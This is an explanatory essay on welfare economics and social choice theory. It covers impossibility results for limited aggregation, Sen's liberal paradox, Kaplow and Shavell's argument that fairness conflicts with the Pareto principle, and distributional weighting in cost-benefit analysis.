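Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that it is very hard to limit aggregation without giving the worst-off absolute priority. With Peter Vallentyne, Fleurbaey and colleagues derived a contradiction from four principles that each look modest:

- **Protection:** When the worst-off are very poor and the best-off very rich, any gain to one of the worst-off justifies some sufficiently small loss to each of the best-off, however many of them there are. This applies only if the person who gains stays poor and below average, and the best-off stay rich.
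- **Aggregation:** In a large enough population, it is an improvement if one person loses a small enough amount and everyone else gains a large enough amount.
- **Replication invariance:** If we copy every person in two outcomes the same number of times, their ranking stays the same.
- **No cycles:** A series of improvements never leads to an outcome that is worse than the starting point.

To see the conflict, suppose protection lets a gain of at least 2 to someone below 10 justify a loss of 1 to each person above 80. Suppose also that aggregation applies to populations of five or more, when one person loses less than 5 and everyone else gains at least 50. The contradiction then takes four steps:

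1. Start with 100 people at 0 and 400 people at 200. Give one poor person 3 units and take 1 unit from each rich person. By protection, this is an improvement.
2. Do the same for the other 99 poor people, one at a time. Each change is an improvement. At the end, the poor are at 3 and the rich are at 100.
3. Now consider a society of five. By aggregation, (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), because one person loses 3 and the other four gain 100 each.
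4. Copy everyone in that society a hundred times. By replication invariance, having 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200 is better than having 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100.

The starting point is therefore better than the result of a hundred improvements, because protection limits what each rich person gives up for one beneficiary but not the total they give up for a hundred. Viewers who miss fifteen minutes of television for each of a hundred people like Jones will miss 25 hours. Replication invariance then converts this sacrifice for a hundred people into a sacrifice for one, made by a hundredth as many people, who each lose as much as before.

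A critic might weaken protection so that it covers only substantial gains, and aggregation so that it covers only trivial losses. If aggregation allows only losses of less than 1 unit, step 3 of the example fails, because one person loses 3. But the Pigou-Dalton principle brings the contradiction back. Suppose 200 people are at 0 and 800 are at 200. Each round gives one poor person 3 units, takes 1 from each rich person, and then spreads the 3 units equally among the poor through small transfers. After fifty rounds, the poor are at 0.75 and the rich at 150. In a society of five with the same proportions, reversing this would take 0.75 from one person and give each of the others 50, which aggregation counts as an improvement.

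With enough copies of the population, we can make each poor person's share of the gain as small as we like. This helps explain the main result of *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*. If we accept replication invariance and deny that tiny gains to many well-off people can justify a much larger loss to the worst-off, we must rank outcomes by the worst-off first, as maximin does.

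### What each theory gives up

Every consistent ranking must reject or weaken at least one of the other three principles. One well-known proposal keeps all three by allowing cycles.

| Rule | Principle it gives up |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Protection |
| Prioritarian sum | Protection |
| Leximin | Aggregation |
| Total shortfall below a poverty line | Aggregation, when the people who gain are above the line |
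| Largest complaint in each pair | No cycles |
| Geometric Gini | Replication invariance |

Thomas Nagel and Scanlon suggested comparing people's complaints one at a time. A person's complaint against an outcome is how much worse off they would be in it than in the alternative, with extra weight given to losses for the worse off. The better outcome is the one whose largest complaint is smaller, so the number of people with small complaints makes no difference. For example, if we weight welfare by taking square roots, (16, 81) is better than (4, 100), because the second person's complaint against (16, 81) is 10 − 9 = 1, while the first person's complaint against (4, 100) is 4 − 2 = 2.

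Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this method produces cycles. (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25). But (0, 0, 25) beats (1, 1, 15), because the third person's complaint against (1, 1, 15) is about 1.13 and nobody's complaint against (0, 0, 25) exceeds 1.

We can avoid the cycle by comparing what each person gets with the best they could get in any available option. With all three options available, (1, 0, 17) wins, but (1, 1, 15) wins if we remove (0, 0, 25), so removing a losing option changes the choice. Relative utilitarianism has a similar defect. Two of the three co-authors think this rules the method out, and the third does not.

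The poverty-line rule avoids both problems. It adds up how far people fall below the line, again with extra weight for the worst off, and uses a prioritarian sum only to break ties. Gains to some people below the line can outweigh losses to others below it, but no gain to people above the line can outweigh a loss to someone below. The drawback is that the rule would bring everyone else down from a comfortable life to the line itself to give one person just below it a very small benefit.

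The geometric Gini rule satisfies every principle except replication invariance. It gives the best-off person a weight of 1 and doubles the weight for each successively worse-off person. The worst-off person's weight always exceeds everyone else's combined, so a one-unit gain to that person outweighs a one-unit loss to each other person. With three people, the worst-off person has a weight of 4, while the other two have weights of 2 and 1, which add up to 3.

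Fleurbaey and colleagues show how the rule changes its verdict when the population doubles.

| Population | Everyone at 5 | Half at 3, half at 10 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 5 + 2×5 = 15 | 10 + 2×3 = 16 | Unequal |
| Four people | 5 + 2×5 + 4×5 + 8×5 = 75 | 10 + 2×10 + 4×3 + 8×3 = 66 | Equal |

Suppose two identical villages have no contact with each other. The rule ranks the unequal outcome higher when applied to each village alone, but ranks the equal outcome higher when applied to both together. A defender could say that inequality is more alarming in a large population because it leaves more people at a disadvantage, but a government would still have to decide which people belong in the same calculation before it could use the rule. The doubling also soon makes the weights extreme. In a group of 31, a unit for the worst-off person counts about a billion times as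 much as a unit for the best-off.

Slower growth in the weights does not solve this. Sakamoto considers a rule that takes square roots of welfare and gives each person a weight about one percent lower than that of the next worse-off person. If a million people are all at 100, then under this rule it would be worse to lower one of them to 90 and raise 999,000 others to 300. Although the weights fall slowly from one person to the next, they are almost zero by the thousandth person from the bottom.

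### How many people have to gain?

Sakamoto distinguishes between requiring a fixed number of people to gain, such as ten, and requiring a fixed share of the population to gain, such as half, before their gains can outweigh one person's small loss.

Requiring a fixed number of gainers conflicts with protection even without replication invariance or Pigou-Dalton transfers. Suppose a loss of 1 to one person is acceptable whenever at least ten others gain 50 each. Start with 100 people at 5 and 4,000 at 200. As before, protection lets us give each poor person 3 units in turn, each time taking 1 unit from every rich person. The poor are then at 8 and the rich at 100. Next, we take 4 units from each poor person, one unit at a time. For each unit taken, we give 50 units each to ten rich people who have not yet received any. The poor end at 4 and the rich at 150. Every step counted as acceptable,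 but everyone is worse off than at the start, which the weak Pareto principle rules out.

Requiring a fixed share blocks this chain, because the same few losses to the poor would have to benefit a large part of the population. Sakamoto proposes a rule that satisfies protection, fixed-share aggregation, anonymity, strong Pareto and the Pigou-Dalton principle:

score = *λ* × (sum of welfare minus the poverty line, for people below it) + (1 − *λ*) × average welfare

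Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much protection the poor get, and it can vary with the size of the population. If *λ* is 0.2, a gain of 1 to one person below the line outweighs any loss of less than 0.25 to each of the others, however many there are. But one poor person's loss of 1 can be outweighed if half the population gains a little over 0.5 each.

The rule violates replication invariance because it adds up the welfare of the poor but averages the welfare of everyone. With *λ* at 0.2, if one poor person loses 1 and three people above the line gain 1 each, the score rises by 0.2. In a society three times as large, where three poor people lose 1 each and nine others gain 1 each, it falls by 0.2. Sakamoto proves that some such violation is unavoidable. Replication invariance requires each person's influence to shrink as the population grows, so one poor person's gain cannot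 outweigh small losses to everybody else unless the poor have absolute priority. If protection applies at every level of welfare and to any gain, only leximin satisfies it along with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance.

Sakamoto worries that the rule can still require terrible sacrifices. If the poverty line is at 0 and *λ* is 0.2, the rule justifies lowering one person from 0 to −100 to raise everyone else from 100 to 200. We could cap how much the gains of the well-off can contribute, but then large improvements for people near the cap would count for almost nothing.

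A more serious problem arises when many people are poor. Suppose that 100,000 people in a country of ten million are below the line and each gains 0.001. With *λ* at 0.2, these gains outweigh a loss of 25 to each of the other 9.9 million, provided they stay above the line. The rule was supposed to stop trivial gains from outweighing large losses, but here it lets trivial gains to the poor do so. Showing that protection and aggregation are compatible is a real advance, but this example is a strong reason not to use the rule with a fixed *λ* in a country with many poor people.

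### When two wards merge

Limited aggregation also leads to puzzling choices between groups of patients. In 2018 Joe Horton published a "fatal dilemma" for it, which Hart explains using hospital wards. Suppose that losing a finger is irrelevant when compared with a death, but relevant when compared with paraplegia or the loss of a limb. When the lesser harms are relevant, one death counts as much as two cases of paraplegia, four lost limbs or eight lost fingers.

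Suppose we can help only one of two hospital wards. The north ward has one dying patient, and the south ward has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. Since the loss of a finger is too minor to count against the loss of a life, we choose the north ward. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia arrive in the north ward, and five facing the loss of a limb arrive in the south. The north ward has received more new patients than the south, and their conditions are worse, so we should still choose it.

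But some versions of limited aggregation compare the five limbs with the death and the thousand fingers with the hundred cases of paraplegia. The south ward comes out ahead in both comparisons, so we switch to helping it. Hart agrees with Horton that this result is devastating for any view that implies it.

Voorhoeve's rule avoids the switch in this case because it gives the lost fingers no weight as long as the north ward has a dying patient. But it goes wrong in a similar case. If the north ward has only the hundred patients facing paraplegia and the south has the thousand facing the loss of a finger, the south has priority. If one dying patient then arrives in the north ward and two arrive in the south, the fingers become irrelevant, and the north has priority with claims worth 51 deaths against 2. The south loses its priority because both wards received dying patients, even though it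 received more of them.

A view that avoids such switches faces the other half of Horton's dilemma. In separate choices, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. Putting the two losing groups in one ward and the two winning groups in another gives the wards in Horton's case, where the ward with the losing groups should win. It seems odd that two losing groups could win just by being combined.

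Hart shows that no version of limited aggregation can avoid this. If we instead compare the death with the fingers and the paraplegia with the limbs, the death and the paraplegia both win. Any decision about the merged wards therefore conflicts with the results of one way of splitting them up.

Hart thinks this is acceptable because claims affect one another's relevance, much as footballers affect how well their teammates play. A team can lose even if each of its players is better than their opposite number. Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side to explain when such reversals are justified. In the merged wards, we match the lost limbs with the cases of paraplegia, which easily outweigh them. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, so the lost fingers stay irrelevant and the north ward wins. The method also handles the case that Voorhoeve's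 rule gets wrong, since the dying patients, one in each ward, cancel out and the south still wins.

Horton designed an example to make these reversals look absurd. On your left, one button saves the dying patient and another saves the five limbs. On your right, one button saves the hundred people from paraplegia and another saves the thousand fingers. If your arms are long enough to press one button on each side at once, you seem to face a single choice between merged groups. If your arms are slightly too short, you face two separate choices and should save different people.

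Hart replies that it matters whether your choice on one side limits your choice on the other, not how long your arms are. The choices limit each other when the wards merge, but not with Horton's buttons. This answers the example but creates a problem for public policy. A health service pays for all its treatments from one budget, so each choice limits the others. Patients with minor ailments might then have no claim because someone else is dying, even though they would have had one if their treatment were funded separately. Who gets treated could therefore depend on how a government divides its accounts.

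### Three islands in the fog

Matching claims more carefully does not help when each side has only one kind of claim. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) describes a ship carrying medicine for three islands. Without the medicine, the one person on the small island will die, each of the 1,000 people on the middle island will lose an arm, and each of the million on the large island will lose a finger. Limited aggregation favours the middle island over the small one, because losing an arm is relevant to losing a life, and the large island over the middle one, because losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm. But it favours the small island over the large one, because losing a finger is irrelevant to losing a life.

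Thick fog hides the ship's position from everyone. The captain knows only that it is in one of three equally likely places. From each place, the ship can reach a nearby island quickly or a more distant one after a stressful delay, but not both.

| Nearby island | More distant island |
|---|---|
| Small | Middle |
| Middle | Large |
| Large | Small |

If the delay is a minor harm, limited aggregation favours the more distant island wherever the ship is, so the captain can decide to go there without waiting for the fog to clear. But this choice makes every islander's prospects worse, because each has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever rule the captain follows, and going to the nearby island would spare them the delay.

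Kowalczyk shows that a supporter of limited aggregation has to reject one of three principles. The first is that we should not choose an option that gives everybody worse prospects. The second is that we should choose whatever would be right in every possible state of the world. The third is that, other things being equal, a given chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one. Kowalczyk thinks rejecting the third is the least plausible option, which leaves a choice between judging people's prospects and judging how things turn out.

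An older puzzle about shipwrecked passengers also used everyone's prospects to challenge limited aggregation, but it relied on the assumption that people would accept a small risk of death to avoid a likely migraine. The island case does not need that assumption. Its trouble comes from the cycle, and the fog shows that following the cycle can leave everyone with worse prospects. The fog alone does not cause the trouble, because a captain who simply adds up the harms would rank the large island first and the small one last, and would therefore stay near the large island.

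### Do people limit aggregation?

Philosophers who limit aggregation often say they are following common sense. Luptakova and Voorhoeve tested this claim with an online survey of the UK public. They analysed answers from 389 people, after excluding those who did not rank the severity of three conditions as intended: a mildly uncomfortable nail disease, paraplegia and a fatal disorder.

Participants advised a health service on whether to cure 100 people of the fatal disorder or 100 people of one of the other conditions. If they chose the fatal disorder, they said how many cures of the other condition would be as good as curing those 100 people, or that no number would be enough. In response, 71 percent answered that no number would be enough when the alternative was curing the nail disease, compared with 13 percent when it was curing paraplegia.

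A third of participants answered as limited aggregation predicts, letting some number of paraplegia cures outweigh the deaths but no number of nail cures. Only 12 percent let enough cures of either condition outweigh the deaths, and another 12 percent let no number of either do so. The other 44 percent fitted none of these patterns, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and curing 100 people of a less severe condition.

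In these figures, paraplegia and death count as equally urgent for anyone who rated them almost equally severe. Under a stricter count, the share of limited aggregators falls to 25 percent, still more than twice the share of full aggregators. The survey therefore supports the claim that unlimited aggregation is unpopular, but it does not show that most people accept any particular limit. Participants were not asked whether they used an absolute threshold or compared the strength of claims.

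Another experiment gives a reason to be cautious about such judgements. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) asked 82 people, mostly students, to choose between treating a larger group for a smaller harm and a smaller group for a greater harm. Each participant faced sixteen choices three times. The researchers suspected that when two harms look similar, people ignore the difference and help the larger group.

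To test this, they included choices where helping the larger group would do less good in total and favour people who were already better off. For example, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, restoring 50 people from 0.95 to perfect health adds 2.5 units, and restoring 30 people from 0.91 adds 2.7. The utilitarian sum, prioritarianism and leximin all favour the 30. The experiment indicated that just over 40 percent of participants used the similarity shortcut, which led them to favour the larger group in such choices.

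The shortcut can also produce cycles, because small differences in harm can add up to a difference that nobody would ignore. This casts more doubt on some of the judgements behind limited aggregation than on others. Someone who refuses to trade a life for any number of nail cures is comparing harms that are obviously different, so the shortcut does not explain the refusal. It better explains why people choose by the number of people affected when the harms seem close. Kowalczyk's cycle depends on two such judgements, one about arms and lives and the other about fingers and arms.

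## Can rights and fairness be respected without making everyone worse off?

Limits on aggregation protect people who stand to lose a great deal. Rights can also protect choices where much less is at stake, such as which book to read. Such rights conflict with utilitarianism, which would override them whenever enough people disapproved of the book. In 1970 Sen proved that they also conflict with the Pareto principle.

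### One book and two readers

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells Sen's example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude does not want to read the book, but would be even more upset if Lewd enjoyed it. Lewd would like to read it, but would get even more pleasure from Prude's discomfort in reading it.

| | Prude's order | Lewd's order |
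|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each of them has a right to decide whether they themselves read the book.

1. Whether Lewd reads or nobody does is up to Lewd, who prefers to read. Society must therefore rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads or nobody does is up to Prude, who prefers not to. Society must therefore rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
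3. Both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, society must do the same.

This is a cycle, so every outcome is worse than one of the others. Sen's theorem generalises the example by showing that if at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, some possible preferences will produce a cycle.

D. K. Osborne objected that the Pareto principle cannot conflict with rights, because it applies only when people agree and rights matter only when they disagree. Sen replied that this is true of any single pair of options, but that the contradiction comes from three pairs taken together.

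Welfare numbers offered a way out of Arrow's theorem, but they do not help here. Suppose each person gets a welfare of 10 from their best outcome, 6 from the middle one and 0 from the worst. The totals are then 16 if Prude reads, 10 if nobody reads and 6 if Lewd reads. Ranking the outcomes by total welfare avoids the cycle, but only by going against each person's preference about their own reading.

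### Ways out of the cycle

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. Prude would rather not read it, but insisting on that right is pointless if Lewd will then read it. The best outcome is therefore "Prude reads". Chang and Brian Barry both support this solution. Barry argues that liberalism protects people from unwanted interference, not from trades they want to make.

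Sen objects that under Gibbard's proposal, a shared wish to meddle overrides rights whenever the two conflict. He also points out that Lewd cannot be sure Prude will read the book. Chang replies that this uncertainty makes the trade hard to carry out but does not show that its outcome would be bad, which is what matters for ranking outcomes.

Sen's best objection is that Lewd might refuse the trade on principle, believing people should mind their own business. In that case, Chang says, Lewd does not prefer the trade all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. But Lewd might still be happier if Prude read the book, so the conflict with rights remains if the Pareto principle is about happiness and disappears only if it is about what people would choose. Chang thinks only the ​second version has moral force, because Lewd is entitled to turn down a pleasure. That seems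 right, but it means the principle's authority comes from people's choices and not from their welfare, which is awkward for a theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone.

Another solution is to ignore meddling preferences. If we count only what each person wants for their own reading, "Lewd reads" comes first and the Pareto principle no longer supports "Prude reads". But as in the case of Maria and the opera, the planner then chooses an outcome that everyone involved likes less. Sen noticed that a society can avoid this if at least one person always prefers that others' rights be respected and wants that preference to count, because people then never unanimously favour violating a right. However, this depends on who happens to live in the society, and neither Prude nor Lewd has such preferences.

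Nozick argues that rights, like the rules of a game, determine who may make which move without ranking the results. Prude decides not to read, Lewd decides to read, and society never has to rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". A planner may still rank outcomes, but may choose only among those that people's rights leave open, "if there are any choices left to make!"

This removes the cycle but not the conflict behind it. Unless Prude and Lewd can make a binding agreement, exercising their rights gives them an outcome they both like less than another. Nozick's proposal also lacks a way to judge the results of different sets of rights, which we need to decide that reading a shocking book is a protected choice but playing loud music at night is not.

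### A proof against every kind of fairness

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, concluded that it should not, and extended their argument far beyond rights. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they argue that the principle conflicts with every method that gives weight to anything except people's welfare. They criticize, for example, the ideas that punishment should fit the crime and that wrongdoers should compensate their victims.

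*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) explains the proof with two legal systems, which it calls Fair and Unfair.

1. In Fair, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In Unfair, they pay fines instead, and social insurance supports the victims. The amounts are set so that everyone is equally well off in both systems. Someone who gives compensation any weight of its own must rank Fair higher.
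2. Now suppose that Unfair becomes slightly cheaper to run, and everyone receives an equal share of the saving, perhaps a penny each.
3. By continuity, a small enough saving cannot overturn a definite preference for Fair. If a penny would do so, we can make the saving smaller.
4. Fair therefore still ranks higher. But everyone is better off in the cheaper version of Unfair, so this ranking violates the Pareto principle.

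For example, suppose a rule adds up welfare and gives a bonus of 10 points when wrongdoers compensate their victims. If two people each have a welfare of 50, Fair scores 110 and Unfair scores 100. If both people instead have 51 in Unfair, it scores 102, so the rule still prefers Fair, although both people are worse off there. Reducing the bonus doesn't help, because the same problem arises whenever the total gain in welfare is smaller than the bonus.

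The proof requires continuity in only one good that everybody values, such as money. It also assumes that a rule gives each outcome a single score, which makes its rankings transitive: if *x* is no worse than *y* and *y* is no worse than *z*, then *x* is no worse than *z*. Without transitivity, a rule could rank *x* and *y* equally whenever everyone's welfare is the same in both, yet rank *x* above a third option *z* and *z* above *y*. Such a rule is not welfarist, because *x* and *y* rank differently against *z* even though everyone's welfare is the same in both. But the proof doesn't apply to it, because the proof starts from a case where a rule ranks one of two such outcomes directly above the other.

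Few people would give up transitivity to save fairness. Continuity is easier to question, because even some purely welfarist rules violate it. Leximin ranks (5, 20) above (5, 10). But if we add 0.01 to each person's welfare in the second outcome, making it (5.01, 10.01), leximin ranks it above (5, 20). The ranking reverses however small the addition. Rejecting continuity is not a logical error, though it may be a mistake for other reasons.

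### How much does the proof cover?

In a comment on the 2001 article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the proof for a single society whose members have fixed preferences. But social choice theorists usually use "welfarism" in a stronger sense, which requires a method to rank distributions of welfare in the same way whatever preferences people have.

Suppose a method adds up people's welfare in most societies, but adds up the square roots of their welfare in any society that includes a sadist. Within each society, only welfare levels affect the ranking, and a change that makes everyone better off always counts as an improvement. But the choice of formula depends on other information. The method can rank *x* and *y* differently in two societies that have the same welfare levels in each option, because people's attitudes to some other option may show that one society includes a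 sadist. This violates a form of independence, which Kaplow and Shavell would also have to assume to rule out methods like this.

In their reply, also published under that title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but call the point "irrelevant" to their purpose. Someone who thinks that punishment should fit the crime wants a society to prefer fitting punishments in its own decisions. They would not be satisfied if every society ignored whether punishments fit and societies differed only in how they weighed people's welfare. This is a good defence of the theorem as an argument against the principles that lawyers and philosophers actually propose, but the proof does not fully justify the word "any" in the title.

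### A fairness rule that people can waive

Chang had already tried to build a rule that gives weight to fairness and never violates the Pareto principle. It extends Gibbard's idea by giving everyone a right to the fairest outcome, which they can waive only if all agree. In simplified form, the procedure for making a choice is:

1. Find the fairest available option.
2. If no other option is better for everyone, choose it.
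3. Otherwise, keep only the options that are better for everyone than the fairest one, and repeat the procedure with those.

Chang illustrates this with a society that must decide both who reads the book and how to divide a fixed amount of wealth between Prude and Lewd. Suppose Lewd also enjoys seeing Prude poor, and their welfare is as follows.

| Option | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
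| Lewd reads, equal wealth | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Prude reads, equal wealth | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Prude reads, more wealth for Lewd | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The options are listed from fairest to least fair, if fairness means ignoring malice and meddling. Maximizing the utilitarian sum selects the last one, partly because Lewd enjoys Prude's poverty. Chang's procedure starts from the first option and moves to the second because both people gain. It rules out the third because Prude would have only 6 and is entitled to at least the 10 the fairest option provides.

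Kaplow and Shavell object that the only fairness left in this example concerns the distribution of wealth, a kind of fairness they never meant to criticise. Chang (2000) replies in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that they had exempted only views of distribution based entirely on people's welfare. Prude's protection depends on why Lewd wants the money, which is the kind of information Kaplow and Shavell wanted to exclude.

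The procedure violates continuity. If reading the book makes Prude better off by even 0.001, both people waive their right to the fairest option, but if it makes Prude worse off by 0.001, Prude can refuse. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a penny could change the whole basis of a decision. They point out that continuity would hold even if a rule let one dollar of savings outweigh up to a trillion dollars' worth of unfairness. They argue that giving up continuity means letting a billionth of a cent per person outweigh any amount of unfairness.

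Chang replies that this happens only when everyone gains. Principles of fairness are meant to determine when some people may be made to give something up for others. That question arises when a change costs Prude a penny but not when it benefits Prude, even if the two changes are almost the same size. This is a good reason to treat them differently, and it shows that fairness can do much more in Chang's theory than break exact ties.

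### Can an option nobody chooses change what is fair?

The procedure also violates independence, and this is harder to defend. Suppose the only copy of the book is in a language that Lewd cannot read. The available outcomes are "nobody reads" and "Prude reads", and Chang's procedure chooses "nobody reads", because Prude doesn't want to read. Then Lewd finds a dictionary. "Lewd reads" becomes possible and is the fairest option, but both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the procedure chooses "Prude reads". Finding the dictionary has reversed the ranking of "nobody reads" and "Prude reads", even though Lewd doesn't use it in either outcome.

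Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of reversal "absurd". They add that people could spend money to make new options possible just to change the decision, even if nobody intends to choose those options. Chang replies that if Lewd could learn the language, "Lewd reads" already counts as possible, so Lewd need not spend anything. The reversal itself follows from taking waivers seriously, because Prude has a reason to make a deal only if Lewd could otherwise read the book.

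That explains why Prude would agree, but it is less clear why the agreement should change which outcome is better. Prude would still prefer that nobody read the book, and the only change is that Lewd now has something to bargain with. Relative utilitarianism has a similar defect, and anyone who counts that defect against relative utilitarianism should count it against Chang's rule too.

Kaplow and Shavell give a more dramatic example with three regimes. In A, a rich, unpleasant man named Bill flourishes while everyone else is close to starvation, but nobody's rights are violated. B makes everyone else far better off, but it costs Bill one cent and trivially violates one of his rights. C violates no rights but costs Bill a great deal, and everyone else does better than in A but worse than in B. On their reading, Chang must choose A over B because Bill refuses to waive his right. But if C is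 also available, it beats A because it produces more welfare, and everyone prefers B to C, so Chang must choose B.

Chang answers that no reasonable standard of fairness would entitle Bill to a regime in which everyone else nearly starves. This rules out the verdict for A but not the reversal, because the dictionary case uses the standard Chang himself recommends.

A theorist can keep either continuity or independence by giving up the other. To keep independence, they can use fairness only to break ties between outcomes that are equally good for welfare. To keep continuity, they can use the fairest available option to set the weight on each person's welfare, then add up the weighted welfare. This weighted rule always favours changes that benefit everyone, but adding an option can change the weights and so reverse other rankings. Chang's procedure gives up both conditions, but it lets people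 insist on the fairest outcome whenever someone would lose by leaving it.

### Should fairness or the Pareto principle give way?

Kaplow and Shavell have another argument, which does not assume continuity. Suppose every driver is equally likely to injure someone and to be injured, and two rules differ only in their running costs. Making injurers compensate their victims costs each driver $30 a year in legal fees, while public insurance costs $10. Anyone who chooses the first rule because it is fairer makes every driver $20 a year worse off. Kaplow and Shavell think such cases are especially important because people who apply several well-known tests of impartiality, including the Golden Rule, in effect judge principles as if everyone were in the same position.

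This is a powerful objection to a fairness rule that people cannot waive, because it is hard to say whom the rule is for. The same problem arises in Sen's stories about the tax and the motorcyclist. Suppose they involve the same two people, and either the tax or the accident would take them from (10, 4) to (8, 7). Someone who ranks the tax higher has to decide whether to keep that ranking if the accident would instead leave them at (8.01, 7.01). Even the motorcyclist would then prefer the accident, so we could not defend the tax by saying that it protects him.

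The best argument on the other side is that the Pareto principle ignores why people prefer what they do. If neither Prude's wish to control Lewd's reading nor Lewd's wish to embarrass Prude gives society a reason to act, it seems strange that the two wishes together should be decisive just because the same outcome satisfies both. Sen could therefore say that unanimity matters only when the preferences behind it deserve respect.

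Chang has a good answer, which draws on Scanlon. Satisfying a meddling preference can still benefit the person who has it, even if the preference has no claim on other people. The question of whether it has a claim arises when someone else must make a sacrifice to satisfy it, and nobody is asked to make one when everyone prefers the change. This supports following the Pareto principle when people would agree to the change knowing what it involves. It gives less support to imposing a change on people who would refuse it, on the ground that it would make them happier.

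Someone who always follows the Pareto principle can still care about fairness when people's interests conflict. Kaplow and Shavell get from unanimous cases to all the others by assuming that a rule must treat similar cases similarly, and that assumption is open to dispute. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, goes further, arguing that their proof provides no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics. He imagines a theorist who thinks that everyone's well-being depends only on how many potatoes are in the Grand Canyon, and that each extra potato makes everybody better off. This theorist could follow the Pareto principle perfectly, so the principle cannot establish what welfare is, let alone that nothing else matters.

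Chang also points out that in a large population, somebody will almost certainly prefer the fair outcome, if only because they believe in fairness. Kaplow and Shavell count such beliefs as part of a person's welfare, so one such person can prevent a fair law from making everyone worse off. They can reply that philosophers have always tested principles with hypothetical cases, and that a principle which fails such a test is defective even if the case never arises. That reply is reasonable for someone looking for a perfect principle, but a legislator choosing between real laws will nearly always face winners and losers, where the Pareto principle favours neither side.

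## Can fairness be written into cost-benefit sums and tax formulas?

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on each person's gain or loss and adds up the results. The usual justification is a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay that compensation.

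Suppose an airport must send its planes over either a rich district or a poor one, and the noise would lower every household's welfare by the same amount. A household with an income of £100,000 would pay £1,000 a year to avoid the noise, while one with £20,000 would pay only £200 because it needs the money more. If 1,000 households live in the rich district and 4,000 in the poor one, avoiding the noise is worth £1 million a year to the rich district and £800,000 to the poor one. Moving the planes from the rich district to the poor one therefore passes a cost-benefit test, although the noise then harms four times as many households.

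If the rich households paid the poor ones £900,000, both groups would prefer the move, and it would satisfy the Pareto principle. Without the payment, the poor households just get more noise, even though the rich ones could have compensated them. Hicks hoped that almost everyone would come out ahead over a long series of decisions, since people who lose from one project may gain from the next. That would be a good defence if losses fell at random, but if analysts keep valuing benefits by what people would pay for them, the poor are at a disadvantage every time.

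### When a change and its undoing both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the Kaldor-Hicks test can also give contradictory results. Suppose Ann grows rice and Bob grows beans, and a dam would divert water from her fields to his. Both like a mixed diet. We represent each person's preferences by adding 4 to their sacks of rice and 4 to their sacks of beans, then multiplying the two numbers.

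| Situation | Ann has | Ann's score | Bob has | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dam | 8 rice | 48 | 4 beans | 32 |
| Dam | 4 rice | 32 | 8 beans | 48 |
| Dam, and Bob gives Ann 3 beans | 4 rice, 3 beans | 56 | 5 beans | 36 |
| No dam, and Ann gives Bob 3 rice | 5 rice | 36 | 3 rice, 4 beans | 56 |

Building the dam passes the test, because Bob could give Ann three sacks of beans and both would be better off than without the dam. Once the dam exists, removing it also passes, because Ann could give Bob three sacks of rice and both would be better off than with the dam. A government that followed the test could keep building and demolishing the dam forever, making Ann worse off each time it was built and Bob worse off each time it was demolished.

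This happens because the value of a sack depends on how the beans are distributed. With the dam, Bob has plenty of beans and Ann has none, so a few sacks matter far more to her than to him. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This rule prevents the contradiction, but it leaves the government with no answer about the dam.

### Weighting money by income

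Another approach is to correct the money values themselves. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, its official guidance on appraising public spending, explains how to do this with distributional weights, which count a pound for more when it goes to a poorer group:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)¹·³

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, since £30,000 buys a higher standard of living for one person than for a family of four. They then multiply each group's gain or loss by its weight. Suppose the national median income is £30,000, and a new road would save time for a richer group but bring noise and pollution to a poorer one.

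| Group's median income | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | +£10 million | 0.41 | +£4.1 million |
| £20,000 | −£4 million | 1.69 | −£6.8 million |
| Total | +£6 million | | −£2.7 million |

The road passes without weights but fails with them, though it would pass if the exponent were below about 0.83.

The Green Book's figure of 1.3 is based on a review of international evidence and estimates how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. The formula therefore converts pounds into welfare, which even a utilitarian has to do before adding anything up. It gives no further priority to the worse off, so a prioritarian would want a larger exponent. The figure is easier to defend than most of the numbers in earlier side-rules, because evidence about what money does for people could show that it is wrong. But that evidence has to compare different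 people's welfare, so it is subject to the problems of putting everyone on one scale.

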